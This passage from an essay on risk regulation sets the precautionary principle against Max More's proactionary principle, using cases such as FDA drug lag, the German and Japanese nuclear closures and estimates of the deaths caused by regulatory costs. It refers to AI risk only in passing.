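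System neglect, which Sunstein considered the broadest of the five, is the failure to see that changing one thing changes others. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, where they could drill wells, vaccinate children or raise more cattle. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters, for example by adding cattle that then overgrazed the land. In New York, parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

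These habits of thought can make people overlook half of a problem, but that does not show that any particular fear is exaggerated. They can also make people too calm. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood, and people have no examples to remember of a disaster that has never happened. Sunstein acknowledged that people also neglect the distant future, are too optimistic about their own prospects and persuade themselves that dangerous jobs are safe. A rule that leans towards caution might correct for this, and he accepted that such a rule sometimes leads to good results. He replied that the people on the other side of a dispute can be just as easy to forget. By one projection, European limits on aflatoxin, a cancer-causing mould poison found in nuts and grain, would prevent one death a year in the European Union. World Bank economists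 expected the limits to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent.

### Does anyone hold the strong version?

Defenders of precaution often reply that critics have picked a version hardly anyone believes. The reply works well against the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm, who described a "paradox of precaution" in 2002 while defending research into longer human lifespans. They argued that delaying a risky new practice also does harm, for instance by allowing deaths the practice would have prevented, so the principle would forbid its own use.

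Harris and Holm attacked a version of the precautionary principle that demands measures that remove the possibility of harm altogether, such as a ban, even where the harm is unlikely. They considered this version fairly weak, but neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread Statement goes that far. Harris and Holm's examples were similarly extreme. They wrote that, since people have choked on apple pie, the principle would have required the inventor of apple pie to stop after the first one. Advocates of precaution usually have in mind dangers such as epidemics and the loss of the ozone layer, which could kill thousands of people who never chose the risk.

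Like Wildavsky, they also complained that precaution prevents learning, because it would have stopped anyone from growing the first genetically modified plant and collecting evidence about its safety. The complaint does not apply to a rule that takes effect only when the possible harm is large. Such a rule permits laboratory work and small field trials, where little is at stake, and the results can determine whether larger trials follow.

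The reply works less well against Sunstein, who quoted advocates of very strict versions. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate subcommittee that an activity with uncertain but possibly significant effects should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

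Those advocates can still reject step 2 by saying that the principle restrains new activities and not the rules that restrict them, which is how the Wingspread Statement reads. The principle then gives clear guidance, which is to stop the activity. But its defenders need a reason to count the people a pesticide kills and ignore those who die of malaria without it. They might hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or that the world is usually safer if people leave it alone. Someone who accepts neither view has no reason to count only one side. The strong version therefore gives no guidance if it covers every choice. If it covers only new activities, it counts the harms on only one side, and its defenders still have to answer the ordinary complaint about cost.

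### Adding thresholds

A better fix is to apply the principle only to harms that are credible and severe. It can then favour one option over another, because only some dangers meet that standard.

Suppose, in the arsenic case, that a government takes precautions only against credible risks of more than 50 deaths a year. The old limit might cause 112 deaths and the cost of the new limit might cause 29, so only the old limit exceeds the threshold and the government tightens it. A threshold of 20 would again rule out both limits, while a threshold of 150 would rule out neither, so the principle would not help the government choose. (This comparison leaves out the private wells, for which there was no estimate.) The principle can rank risks only if somebody chooses the threshold and defends it.

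Sunstein thought that a principle amended to avoid this problem would lose most of what made it distinctive and resemble an ordinary weighing of health benefits against health harms. He was partly right, but a regulator can use thresholds to set aside small or far-fetched harms without assigning a probability to every outcome, which helps when nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein also suggested putting the weak version into practice by matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls on the activity.

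### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published what he presented as a formal proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent. He meant that nobody can use it to choose between actions while also accepting some other reasonable rules for making decisions, which is different from Sunstein's argument that it forbids every option. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains the proof and then disputes it.

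Two of the proof's four premises cause the problem. For example, a farming region might have to choose between two pesticides. The stronger one gives better harvests but is more likely to cause a mass poisoning.

- The precautionary premise concerns two options that could end in equally terrible outcomes. If one of them is sufficiently more likely to do so, and the chance is not negligible, people should prefer the other. The region should therefore prefer the weaker pesticide.
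- The "Archimedean" premise allows trade-offs. If the prospects for the harvest get worse, some reduction in the chance of a poisoning makes up for it exactly. The weaker pesticide could therefore be exactly as good as the stronger one.

It cannot be both better and exactly as good. Peterson concluded that the precautionary premise had to go.

Boyer-Kassem replied that a believer in precaution would drop the Archimedean premise. As Peterson himself described it, the point of the principle is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them. Anyone who thinks this has already rejected the premise, so the contradiction is unsurprising.

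Boyer-Kassem also argued that Peterson had misdescribed precaution, and gave the example of a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A kills the team if the plant has one particular fault, which has a 10 per cent chance, and method B kills them if it has any one of five other faults, each with a 4 per cent chance. If only one fault can be present, method B has a 20 per cent chance of killing them, twice that of method A. Peterson's premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each method, 10 per cent against 4, and so recommends method B, which no cautious person would choose. Boyer-Kassem added that the proof assumes a full list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when such a list is impossible. When companies began to sell chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, nobody foresaw damage to the ozone layer.

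Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017) disagreed in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, arguing that the theorem identifies where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis and that someone who rejects a premise is not inconsistent for violating it. He seems right about that, although he did not claim to show that the principle is coherent.

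The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since made this way out harder to defend. He proved a similar result without assuming that people can compare the value of every outcome or the likelihood of every event. The contradiction requires only one pair of options in which the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. A defender of precaution can avoid it only by denying that any such pair exists, which means accepting that no benefit, however large, justifies that much extra risk, a rule few people live by.

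Stewart kept a role for precaution in choices where the probabilities are deeply uncertain. One of his examples is whether to slow AI research. Slowing it might help to prevent human extinction, or it might delay great improvements in millions of lives. His rule for such choices has two stages. People first keep only the options that are best under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. They then judge each remaining option by the estimate least favourable to it, and choose the one that does best. This second, precautionary stage applies only to options that have already passed a comparison of benefits and harms.

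### Counting the benefits as well

A regulator who has to count the unintended harms of a rule should also count its unintended benefits. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz complained that risk tradeoff analysis, whose advocates included Sunstein, covered only the harms. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies against greenhouse gases can be expected to reduce ordinary air pollution too. Leaving out such benefits makes rules look worse than they are. Rascoff and Revesz thought that White House and court review of regulations made the bias worse, because both gave more weight to unintended harms than to unintended benefits.

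Sunstein conceded in a footnote that some rules have benefits of this kind, and the concession affects his own examples. Equipment that removes arsenic from water may also remove other contaminants, and any lives saved that way should be counted along with those lost to private wells.

The paralysis argument survives only as a requirement that regulators count the risks of acting, of not acting and of the options in between. This requirement does not settle which risks are larger, and Sunstein himself favoured strict regulation in some cases and not in others. He thought the facts seemed to justify aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. He supported banning the insecticide DDT in wealthy countries, but thought a ban would do harm in some poor ones, where DDT was the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria. Opponents of an AI safety law who show that delay could lead to deaths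 still have to show that this risk is larger than the risks of going without the law.

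## What caution has cost in medicine and nuclear power

Economists have tried to count the deaths caused by caution, mainly by studying new medicines, closed nuclear plants and the cost of safety rules. Each count compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

### New medicines and the "drug lag"

The modern American rules for medicines date from 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Congress responded to the birth defects by passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective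 as well as safe.

The new requirement had little to do with the disaster that prompted it. Critics writing for the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, note that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide but was still reviewing it when news of its harm came from abroad. They quote two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The case still supports delay, though, because doctors in other countries found out what was wrong with the drug while Kelsey waited, so she did not have to work it out herself.

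In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a study of what the 1962 drug amendments had cost. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a review by critics of the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Peltzman found an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962 and 16 a year in the decade after. A 1985 article in the Cato Institute's journal adds that by 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from the law. He measured these losses mainly in money, so his result is not a count of deaths.

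A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall from 43 to 16 the amendments caused. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and after thalidomide they would probably have tested more carefully anyway. Economists therefore also looked at Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. Drug research became less productive there too, though the fall was smaller, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline.

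Researchers estimate the deaths caused by slow drug approval by picking a drug that later proved to save lives, finding how much earlier it was available elsewhere, and multiplying that delay by the number of deaths the drug prevents each year. Suppose a heart drug prevents 2,000 deaths a year and reaches American patients three years after British ones. The delay then accounts for up to 6,000 deaths. The true figure is probably lower, since doctors take time to adopt a new drug and the company may have caused some of the delay. The method also considers only drugs that turned out well, so a full account would subtract the deaths that the same delays prevented by keeping bad drugs from patients.

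Deaths from delay are hard to see. Doctors can identify a baby harmed by thalidomide, and newspapers can name the official who approved the drug. But when a patient dies of heart disease two years before a treatment arrives, the records show only a death from heart disease. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay, even when it is the more dangerous choice.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* also relies on a comparison with "off-label" prescribing. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others, although the agency has not checked that it works for them. The paper argues that if this goes well, patients may not need the efficacy requirement at all. But an off-label drug has already passed the FDA's safety tests, and doctors know it from its approved use, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if companies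 could sell entirely new drugs without proving that they work.

Even a sophisticated buyer may be unable to tell whether a medicine did anything, because many patients recover, and some die, whatever they take. This is also a reason not to leave proof that medicines work to the market. The economist Marc Law, in a history of American food and drug regulation, treats the benefits of medicines as a "credence good", the term for a benefit that buyers may be unable to judge.

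A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive reviewed early attempts to decide whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily. Its author saw no obvious way to settle the matter, because nobody knows the risks and benefits precisely and people value them differently. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited*, an update of the 1973 study, credits the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. This is good evidence for faster decisions but much weaker evidence against the efficacy test, since the FDA authorised the first vaccine only after a randomised trial with more than 40,000 participants.

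### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan then stopped all its reactors, and Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Economists can learn more from these closures than from the gradual decline in new drugs, because the closures were sudden and unrelated to earlier trends in public health.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effects of Japan's decision to stop its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and his co-authors estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. They compared this with 1,232 deaths connected with the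 evacuation around the plant, and concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

Higher energy prices plausibly caused deaths by leaving homes colder, but the decision to stop the other reactors should be judged by comparing those deaths with the expected deaths from a second accident. That figure is the number of people a second accident would have killed, multiplied by its probability if the reactors had kept running. The first accident's death toll does not settle it, and stopping the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The Japanese government could have prevented some of the winter deaths without restarting any reactors, by helping people pay for heating.

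The German study makes the better comparison. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the increased risk of death from air pollution. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains the method. The economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. They then ran the model with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the economists allowed for Germany's faster investment in renewables.

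Some writers still quote the 2019 working paper, which estimated a cost of about $12 billion a year and about 1,100 extra deaths. The published range is lower, but the conclusion is the same. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports them. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost a little under €200 billion. If an accident in Germany cost €200 billion, the closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented one such accident every 25 to 67 years. The world's more than 400 reactors had had two accidents on that scale in nearly sixty years.

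The result depends on what replaced the reactors. Wildavsky had warned that utilities prevented from building nuclear plants would burn coal, and in Germany they did. A country that closed its coal plants first, and its reactors only once it had enough clean power, would not cause as many deaths. The phase-out still had 81 per cent support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that Germans could easily picture a nuclear accident, and many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

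### How much spending costs one life

If richer is safer, as Wildavsky argued, then an expensive rule causes some deaths even when it creates no new hazard. The decision scientist Ralph Keeney built the first formal model of how expensive a rule has to be to cause one death. In *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990), he took the observed relationship between income and death rates and calculated how many people would die if lower incomes caused the higher rates. His illustrative figure was one death for every $7.25 million of cost.

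Two years later the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used this kind of figure against a proposed rule on air contaminants in workplaces. According to GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992), a report by the audit office of Congress, the rule would have cost $163 million a year and prevented 8 to 13 deaths a year. OMB took a figure of $7.5 million per death from a judge's opinion that cited such research, and divided:

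$163 million ÷ $7.5 million per death ≈ 22 deaths

By these numbers, the rule would cause 9 to 14 more deaths a year than it prevented. OMB suspended its review and sent the rule back.

GAO thought the calculation seriously flawed. In construction, which would bear most of the cost, each worker would lose about $29 a year even if workers paid for the whole rule. GAO considered it highly unlikely that this would seriously affect anyone's health. In the Los Angeles data that Keeney had used, death rates fell as incomes rose to about $20,000 and hardly changed above that. OMB also left out the 31,000 illnesses a year that the rule would prevent. Keeney had called his numbers very preliminary, and he told GAO that OMB had not applied his model properly, though he agreed with the spirit of the attempt. OMB seems to have overlooked inflation as well. Keeney's figures were in 1980 prices, and prices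 had risen about 70 per cent by 1992. Correcting for this alone would reduce the estimate of 22 deaths to about 13.

GAO's main objection was that a link between wealth and health does not show that wealth causes better health. To test this, economists look for people whose incomes changed by luck. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) reviews the results, which conflict. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, but a later one found no effect on adult mortality. Deaths fell by 2 per cent in American counties four or more years after a casino opened on tribal land and brought in money. But when a change in the law gave some American pensioners larger payments than others, those who got more had higher death rates. Broughel and Viscusi think income affects health slowly and matters most in childhood, so short studies of adults tend to miss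 the effect. That may be right, but it also means nobody has measured the effect well.

In *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994), the economist Kip Viscusi proposed a way to estimate how much a regulation must cost people before it leads to one death. He divided the "value of a statistical life" by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and economists usually estimate it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. In the 2017 update it is $9.4 million, and people spend about 10 cents of each extra dollar on health. A rule that costs people $94 million therefore reduces health spending by about $9.4 million, which would have saved one life.

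The table applies the main estimates to the 1992 rule. Among its sources, *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1997) used data on individuals, and *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* later updated Viscusi's approach. The last column adjusts for inflation and is the one to compare with the 8 to 13 deaths the rule was expected to prevent.

| Estimate | Method | Spending that costs one life | Deaths caused by the 1992 rule |
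|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney, 1990 | Link between income and death rates | $7.25 million (1980 dollars) | 13 |
| Keeney, 1997 | The same, with data on individuals | $5 million to $11.5 million (1991 dollars) | 14 to 32 |
| Viscusi, 1994 | Value of a statistical life and health spending | $50 million (1990 dollars) | 3 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, 2017 | The same | $75.4 million to $123.2 million (2015 dollars) | 2 to 4 |
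| *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* | The same | $83.1 million to $133.8 million (2019 dollars) | 2 to 4 |

By Keeney's method, the rule causes at least as many deaths as it prevents, while by Viscusi's it saves lives overall. Viscusi's method avoids the confusion between wealth and health, but only by assuming that an extra dollar of health spending saves lives as efficiently as the value of a statistical life implies. If much of that spending does little good, a rule would have to cost even more before it caused a death.

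On the newer figures, the argument counts against only the most expensive rules. Broughel and Viscusi looked at nine Environmental Protection Agency rules on air pollution, whose average cost per life saved ranged from $200,000 to $24 million. All nine prevent far more deaths than they cause if the agency's estimates of lives saved are right, which Broughel and Viscusi doubt. They also cite a study which found that more than half of 24 federal regulations increased deaths, but that the 24 together reduced them.

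### Warnings that came too early and too late

The best-known collection of evidence on the other side is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, covers 14 cases, including asbestos, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, benzene, medical radiation, overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* lists what the editors asked about each case, including when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did or failed to do about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a trade-press report on the volume, mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

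From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. A 1953 trial found that it did not work, but American doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. A strict efficacy rule in 1953 would have spared many of those daughters, even though nobody yet knew the drug was dangerous.

The editors chose cases in which governments had acted too late, so the volume cannot show how often governments act too early. They had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. The risk was real in about a third of them, and the science was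 still unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were scares that never led to regulation, cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or trade-offs between one risk and another.

Only four were false alarms that had led to regulation: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In the swine flu case, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused some deaths. Wildavsky himself was a source for the list. In a book published in 1995, after his death, he argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. But a federal research programme reported the next year that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States.

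Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count shows only that critics have been careless with examples. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk, which leaves out every unsettled case. This test also leaves out rules against risks that are real but too small to justify them. Germany's phase-out would not count, because nuclear accidents do happen, and neither would a drug that arrives three years late. Peltzman and Jarvis were trying to measure those mistakes.

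### What the cases have in common

Both sides drew on hazards that are easy to study with statistics. Millions of people take medicines, breathe smoke from coal plants or work with dangerous materials every year, so researchers can calculate rates and compare places or periods. Governments already record the outcomes, such as deaths, prices and approval dates. Researchers also knew a good deal about what happens without a drug or a reactor. They had studied coal smoke for decades before Germany closed its reactors, and they knew how many people died of a disease before a new drug arrived.

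None of these hazards threatened civilisation. A government whose rules were too strict or too lax could discover the mistake and change them, though by then people had already died.

Some uses of AI fit this pattern. If a regulator delayed a program that reads X-rays, researchers could estimate the harm much as they would for a late drug. But the break-even calculation for Germany's reactors depended on the cost of an accident and a record of how often accidents happen. Human extinction has no such record, and the €200 billion figure can't be used to estimate its cost.

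## The proactionary principle

Wildavsky and Sunstein mostly criticised strict precaution, whereas Max More wrote a rule to replace it. His proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and requires decision makers to consider all the drawbacks of a restriction, including the benefits people would lose.

### Origins in transhumanism

Transhumanists, as More describes them in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), hope that technology will bring much longer lives, stronger bodies and minds, and "uploading", or moving a mind into a computer. They therefore have a personal reason to dislike slow medical regulation, because a treatment for ageing delayed by thirty years may come after they have died.

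More co-founded the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that held the Vital Progress Summit in February 2004. According to the Extropy Institute's press release (2004), one target of the summit was *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council about using biotechnology to enhance people. The other was the use of the precautionary principle to turn the public against medical research. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing.

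More drew on the summit's discussions, but he meant the principle for any complex decision about technology, not only for transhumanist causes. Adam Thierer has since used the term in debates about AI policy.

### How the text changed

More published version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle* in 2004 as a draft for public comment, with seven factors to consider. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), came out that July. It refers to nine component principles but lists ten. In November More (2005) sent an "almost-final" draft to the institute's mailing list, with not quite the same ten components. The 2013 chapter reduced them to five, which More called "Pro-Actions".

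| Component, November 2005 | What it requires | First version to include it | Place in the 2013 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | Those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof. | 2004 | Preamble |
| Use objective methods | Decision makers follow an explicit procedure and available science, not emotion. | 2004, in brief | Be objective and comprehensive |
| Be comprehensive | They consider every reasonable option, lost opportunities and the risks of substitutes. | 2004, in part | Be objective and comprehensive |
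| Be open | They take account of everyone the decision may affect. | July 2005 | Embrace diverse input |
| Simplify | They use methods no more complex than necessary. | July 2005 | Dropped |
| Prioritize and triage | They rank threats by a list of criteria. | 2004 | Prioritize natural and human risks |
| Apply measures proportionally | They restrict an activity only for probable and severe harm, and no more than the harm justifies. | 2004 | Make response and restitution proportionate |
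| Respect tradeoffs | They let people weigh risks by their own values where feasible. | November 2005 | Embrace diverse input |
| Treat symmetrically | They judge natural and technological risks on the same basis. | 2004 | Prioritize natural and human risks |
| Renew and refresh | They set a point at which to reconsider the decision. | July 2005 | Revisit and revise |

Most of the 2005 additions concern procedure. The main addition in 2013 was a liability rule that whoever is responsible for harm, whether producer or user, should pay for it quickly. Max More also moved the burden of proof out of the numbered components without weakening it.

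His description of the precautionary principle remained harsh. In 2013 he illustrated the principle with wording from Harris and Holm, two of its critics, and wrote that applying it literally would have prohibited aspirin, aeroplanes and knives.

### The main clauses

The freedom-to-innovate clause reverses the Wingspread Statement's burden of proof. Max More objected that under strict precaution, an activist only has to raise a question about possible harm to make the inventor spend money answering it. But he never specified how much evidence a restriction needs, a gap that also troubled the Wingspread group.

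The objectivity clause is more concrete. From July 2005 it called for disinterested experts, review panels, full disclosure of how officials made their forecasts, and a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. More (2006) said in a lecture that using a devil's advocate works very well, but that almost no organisation appoints one. A regulator could adopt all these measures without accepting the rest of the principle.

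Two other clauses correct omissions that Sunstein also criticised. One requires decision makers to estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, which is why a 2007 Econlib article described opportunity cost as the basis of the whole discussion. The other requires them to treat natural risks like technological ones. More's example was farming, where genetically engineered crops receive scrutiny that traditional methods do not, even when natural fertilisers pollute rivers.

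The proportionality clause allows restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also has benefits, officials should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. More added in 2008 that restrictions should be as narrow as possible while still working. He doubted that they would always work, arguing in the lecture that nobody will submit a terrorist device to the Food and Drug Administration for approval.

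The ranking rule tells officials which threats to deal with first. In November 2005 it gave priority to:

- people and other intelligent life over other species,
- human health over the environment alone, within reasonable limits,
- immediate threats over distant ones,
- known and proven threats over hypothetical ones,
- more certain threats over less certain ones,
- irreversible or persistent effects over transient ones.

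The last item gives the principle its own reason for caution. It was there in 2004 and survived every revision, including the March 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, which dropped the preference for intelligent life over other species. But a danger such as human extinction may be irreversible and also distant, hypothetical and uncertain, and More did not say how much weight each item carries. The early versions present the last two items as ways of finding the measure with the highest "expectation value", meaning its average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. In 2013 a measure's payoff became another item on the list.

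Max More also criticised versions of the precautionary principle for mentioning "irreversible harm" without explaining irreversibility, but he did not explain it either. Economists and philosophers have worked out more exact rules for irreversible harm.

### A vaccine that might kill everyone

The clauses can support opposite decisions about a technology that will probably do a lot of good but might cause an irreversible disaster. Suppose scientists on an island of one million people develop a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold. It has a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of mutating and killing everyone.

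Expected lives saved: 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980

Expected deaths: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

On average, releasing the vaccine leads to a net loss of about 8,000 lives, so expected value counts against it. The discount for adaptation could change this. If the islanders could save 90 per cent of the victims by isolating the sick, the expected deaths would fall to 1,000 and release would save more lives than it took. The discount does not apply to extinction, because people cannot adapt to it.

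The proportionality clause may still allow the vaccine. It tests probability and severity separately, and an official could reasonably decide that 1 per cent is not a significant probability. An expected-value calculation multiplies the two, so a severe enough outcome makes up for a low probability. The preference for avoiding irreversible harm would not stop the official from allowing the vaccine, because the ranking rule applies to a choice among protective measures, and an official who finds the probability insignificant never has to make that choice.

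The burden of proof causes a different conflict when experts disagree about the probability. Expected deaths from release equal expected lives saved at a risk of about 0.2 per cent. Suppose one group of experts puts the risk at 1 per cent, another puts it at 0.01 per cent, and the available evidence doesn't settle the matter. The opponents cannot prove that the risk is above 0.2 per cent, so if they bear the burden of proof, the release goes ahead. An official who gives the two estimates equal weight stops it, because the average risk is about 0.5 per cent, which means 5,050 expected deaths against 1,990 lives saved.

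More gave no rule for such conflicts. The most sensible reading is that the burden of proof requires opponents to produce evidence and a fair comparison, and decides only close cases. Officials would decide all other cases by expected value, which would keep the vaccine in the laboratory. They would also have to look for other options, such as a trial with volunteers in strict isolation. But this reading removes much of the protection that More wanted for innovators.

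### Kelly's version: testing technologies in use

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, simplified More's ten components to five in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on his blog The Technium. Kelly's version seems to have come before More's 2013 chapter, since it cites only the 2004 and 2005 texts. More's chapter also has five "Pro-Actions", which is Kelly's term, and repeats Kelly's idea of treating daily use as a large-scale experiment.

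Kelly's case rests on second-order effects, which appear only after many people have adopted a technology. People worried at first that car engines would explode or brakes would fail. The greater harms turned out to be pollution, deaths among people outside the car, and long commutes, none of which a test of one car could reveal. Kelly therefore wanted people to try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists. Users and other inventions keep changing a technology, so it is never "proven safe". His five steps are to anticipate problems, assess the technology continuously, rank the risks, compensate victims quickly and redirect harmful technologies to better uses. DDT, for example, could move from crop spraying to protecting homes against malaria.

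Constant monitoring is better than approving a product once and never reviewing it. But Kelly's own example of cars shows its limits, because by the time people understood what cars did to cities, they had built the cities around them. The international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons largely ended their production, which counts against his claim that prohibiting a technology does not work and only moves it elsewhere. His ranking rule also keeps More's preference for addressing known threats over hypothetical ones but omits More's preference for preventing irreversible harm, so it is less cautious than More's about the dangers that monitoring would reveal too late.

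### Fuller and Lipinska: risk as a public duty

The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turned the principle into a political programme in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Whereas Max More wanted governments to leave innovators alone unless there was good reason to interfere, they wanted a welfare state that encourages people to take risks and looks after them when things go badly. They considered taking part in scientific experiments a right and perhaps a duty.

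In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) argued that people owe a debt to ancestors whose dangerous and often violent experiments made modern life possible. He thought the right response was to take comparable risks, with better monitoring, publicity about the results and compensation for those harmed. In an interview with the Breakthrough Institute, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he argued that combinations of biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing can be tested adequately only in the real world.

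Compensation partly answers Short's complaint that Wildavsky ignored the people injured by failed experiments. But money cannot replace a life, and a duty to take part would override the choices that More's tradeoffs clause protects. The scheme also works only if people survive to pay and receive the compensation. An essay published by the Lifeboat Foundation takes the proactionary attitude to catastrophe further. It criticizes Nick Bostrom for treating existential risk from superintelligence as a threat rather than an opportunity, and suggests that the death of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the death of everyone, which seems no reassurance even if true.

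### Cost-benefit analysis or a reversed bias

In *Knowledge kills action*, Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ in degree rather than kind. Both require some study of risks before people act, and both allow restrictions. Max More could present them as opposites only by describing precaution in its most extreme form. Holbrook and Briggle point out that his own condition for restrictions, significant probability and severity of harm, leaves officials plenty of room to impose them.

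Holbrook and Briggle also doubt that either principle can settle a dispute. Fuller had described precautionary policymakers as trying to prevent the worst outcome and proactionary ones as pursuing the best available opportunity. Decision theorists call these rules maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax, which picks the option whose best outcome is best. In a dispute over fracking, however, an environmentalist may see pollution as the worst outcome while an investor sees a poor return as the worst, so both can claim to be cautious. Holbrook and Briggle want people to argue about such values openly, case by case, rather than hide them behind a principle.

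Maximax describes Fuller's position better than More's. Someone following it would release the island vaccine at any probability of disaster short of certainty, whereas More wanted measures in proportion to the size and probability of harm. His principle is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with some good advice about procedure, if the burden of proof is left out. If that burden is heavy, the principle has the fault he found in precaution, because one side wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive. More said in 2006 that the principle was biased against neither innovation nor caution, but that is hard to reconcile with a clause that always places the burden on the same side.

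A bias towards innovation might still be useful where fear of blame makes officials lean towards delay, as it may with new drugs. A presumption in favour of approval could bring their decisions closer to the right balance, though how strong it should be depends on the case. Companies often know most about the risks of their own products, and if their critics have to prove danger, a company can gain by not looking for it.

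### More on AI risk

More's 2013 chapter mentioned a superintelligent AI that "does away with human beings" as a possible cause of extinction. He thought that people should discuss such risks without obsessing over them, and that stopping progress was itself risky. He returned to the subject in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood criticised the essay in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), and More replied in the comments.

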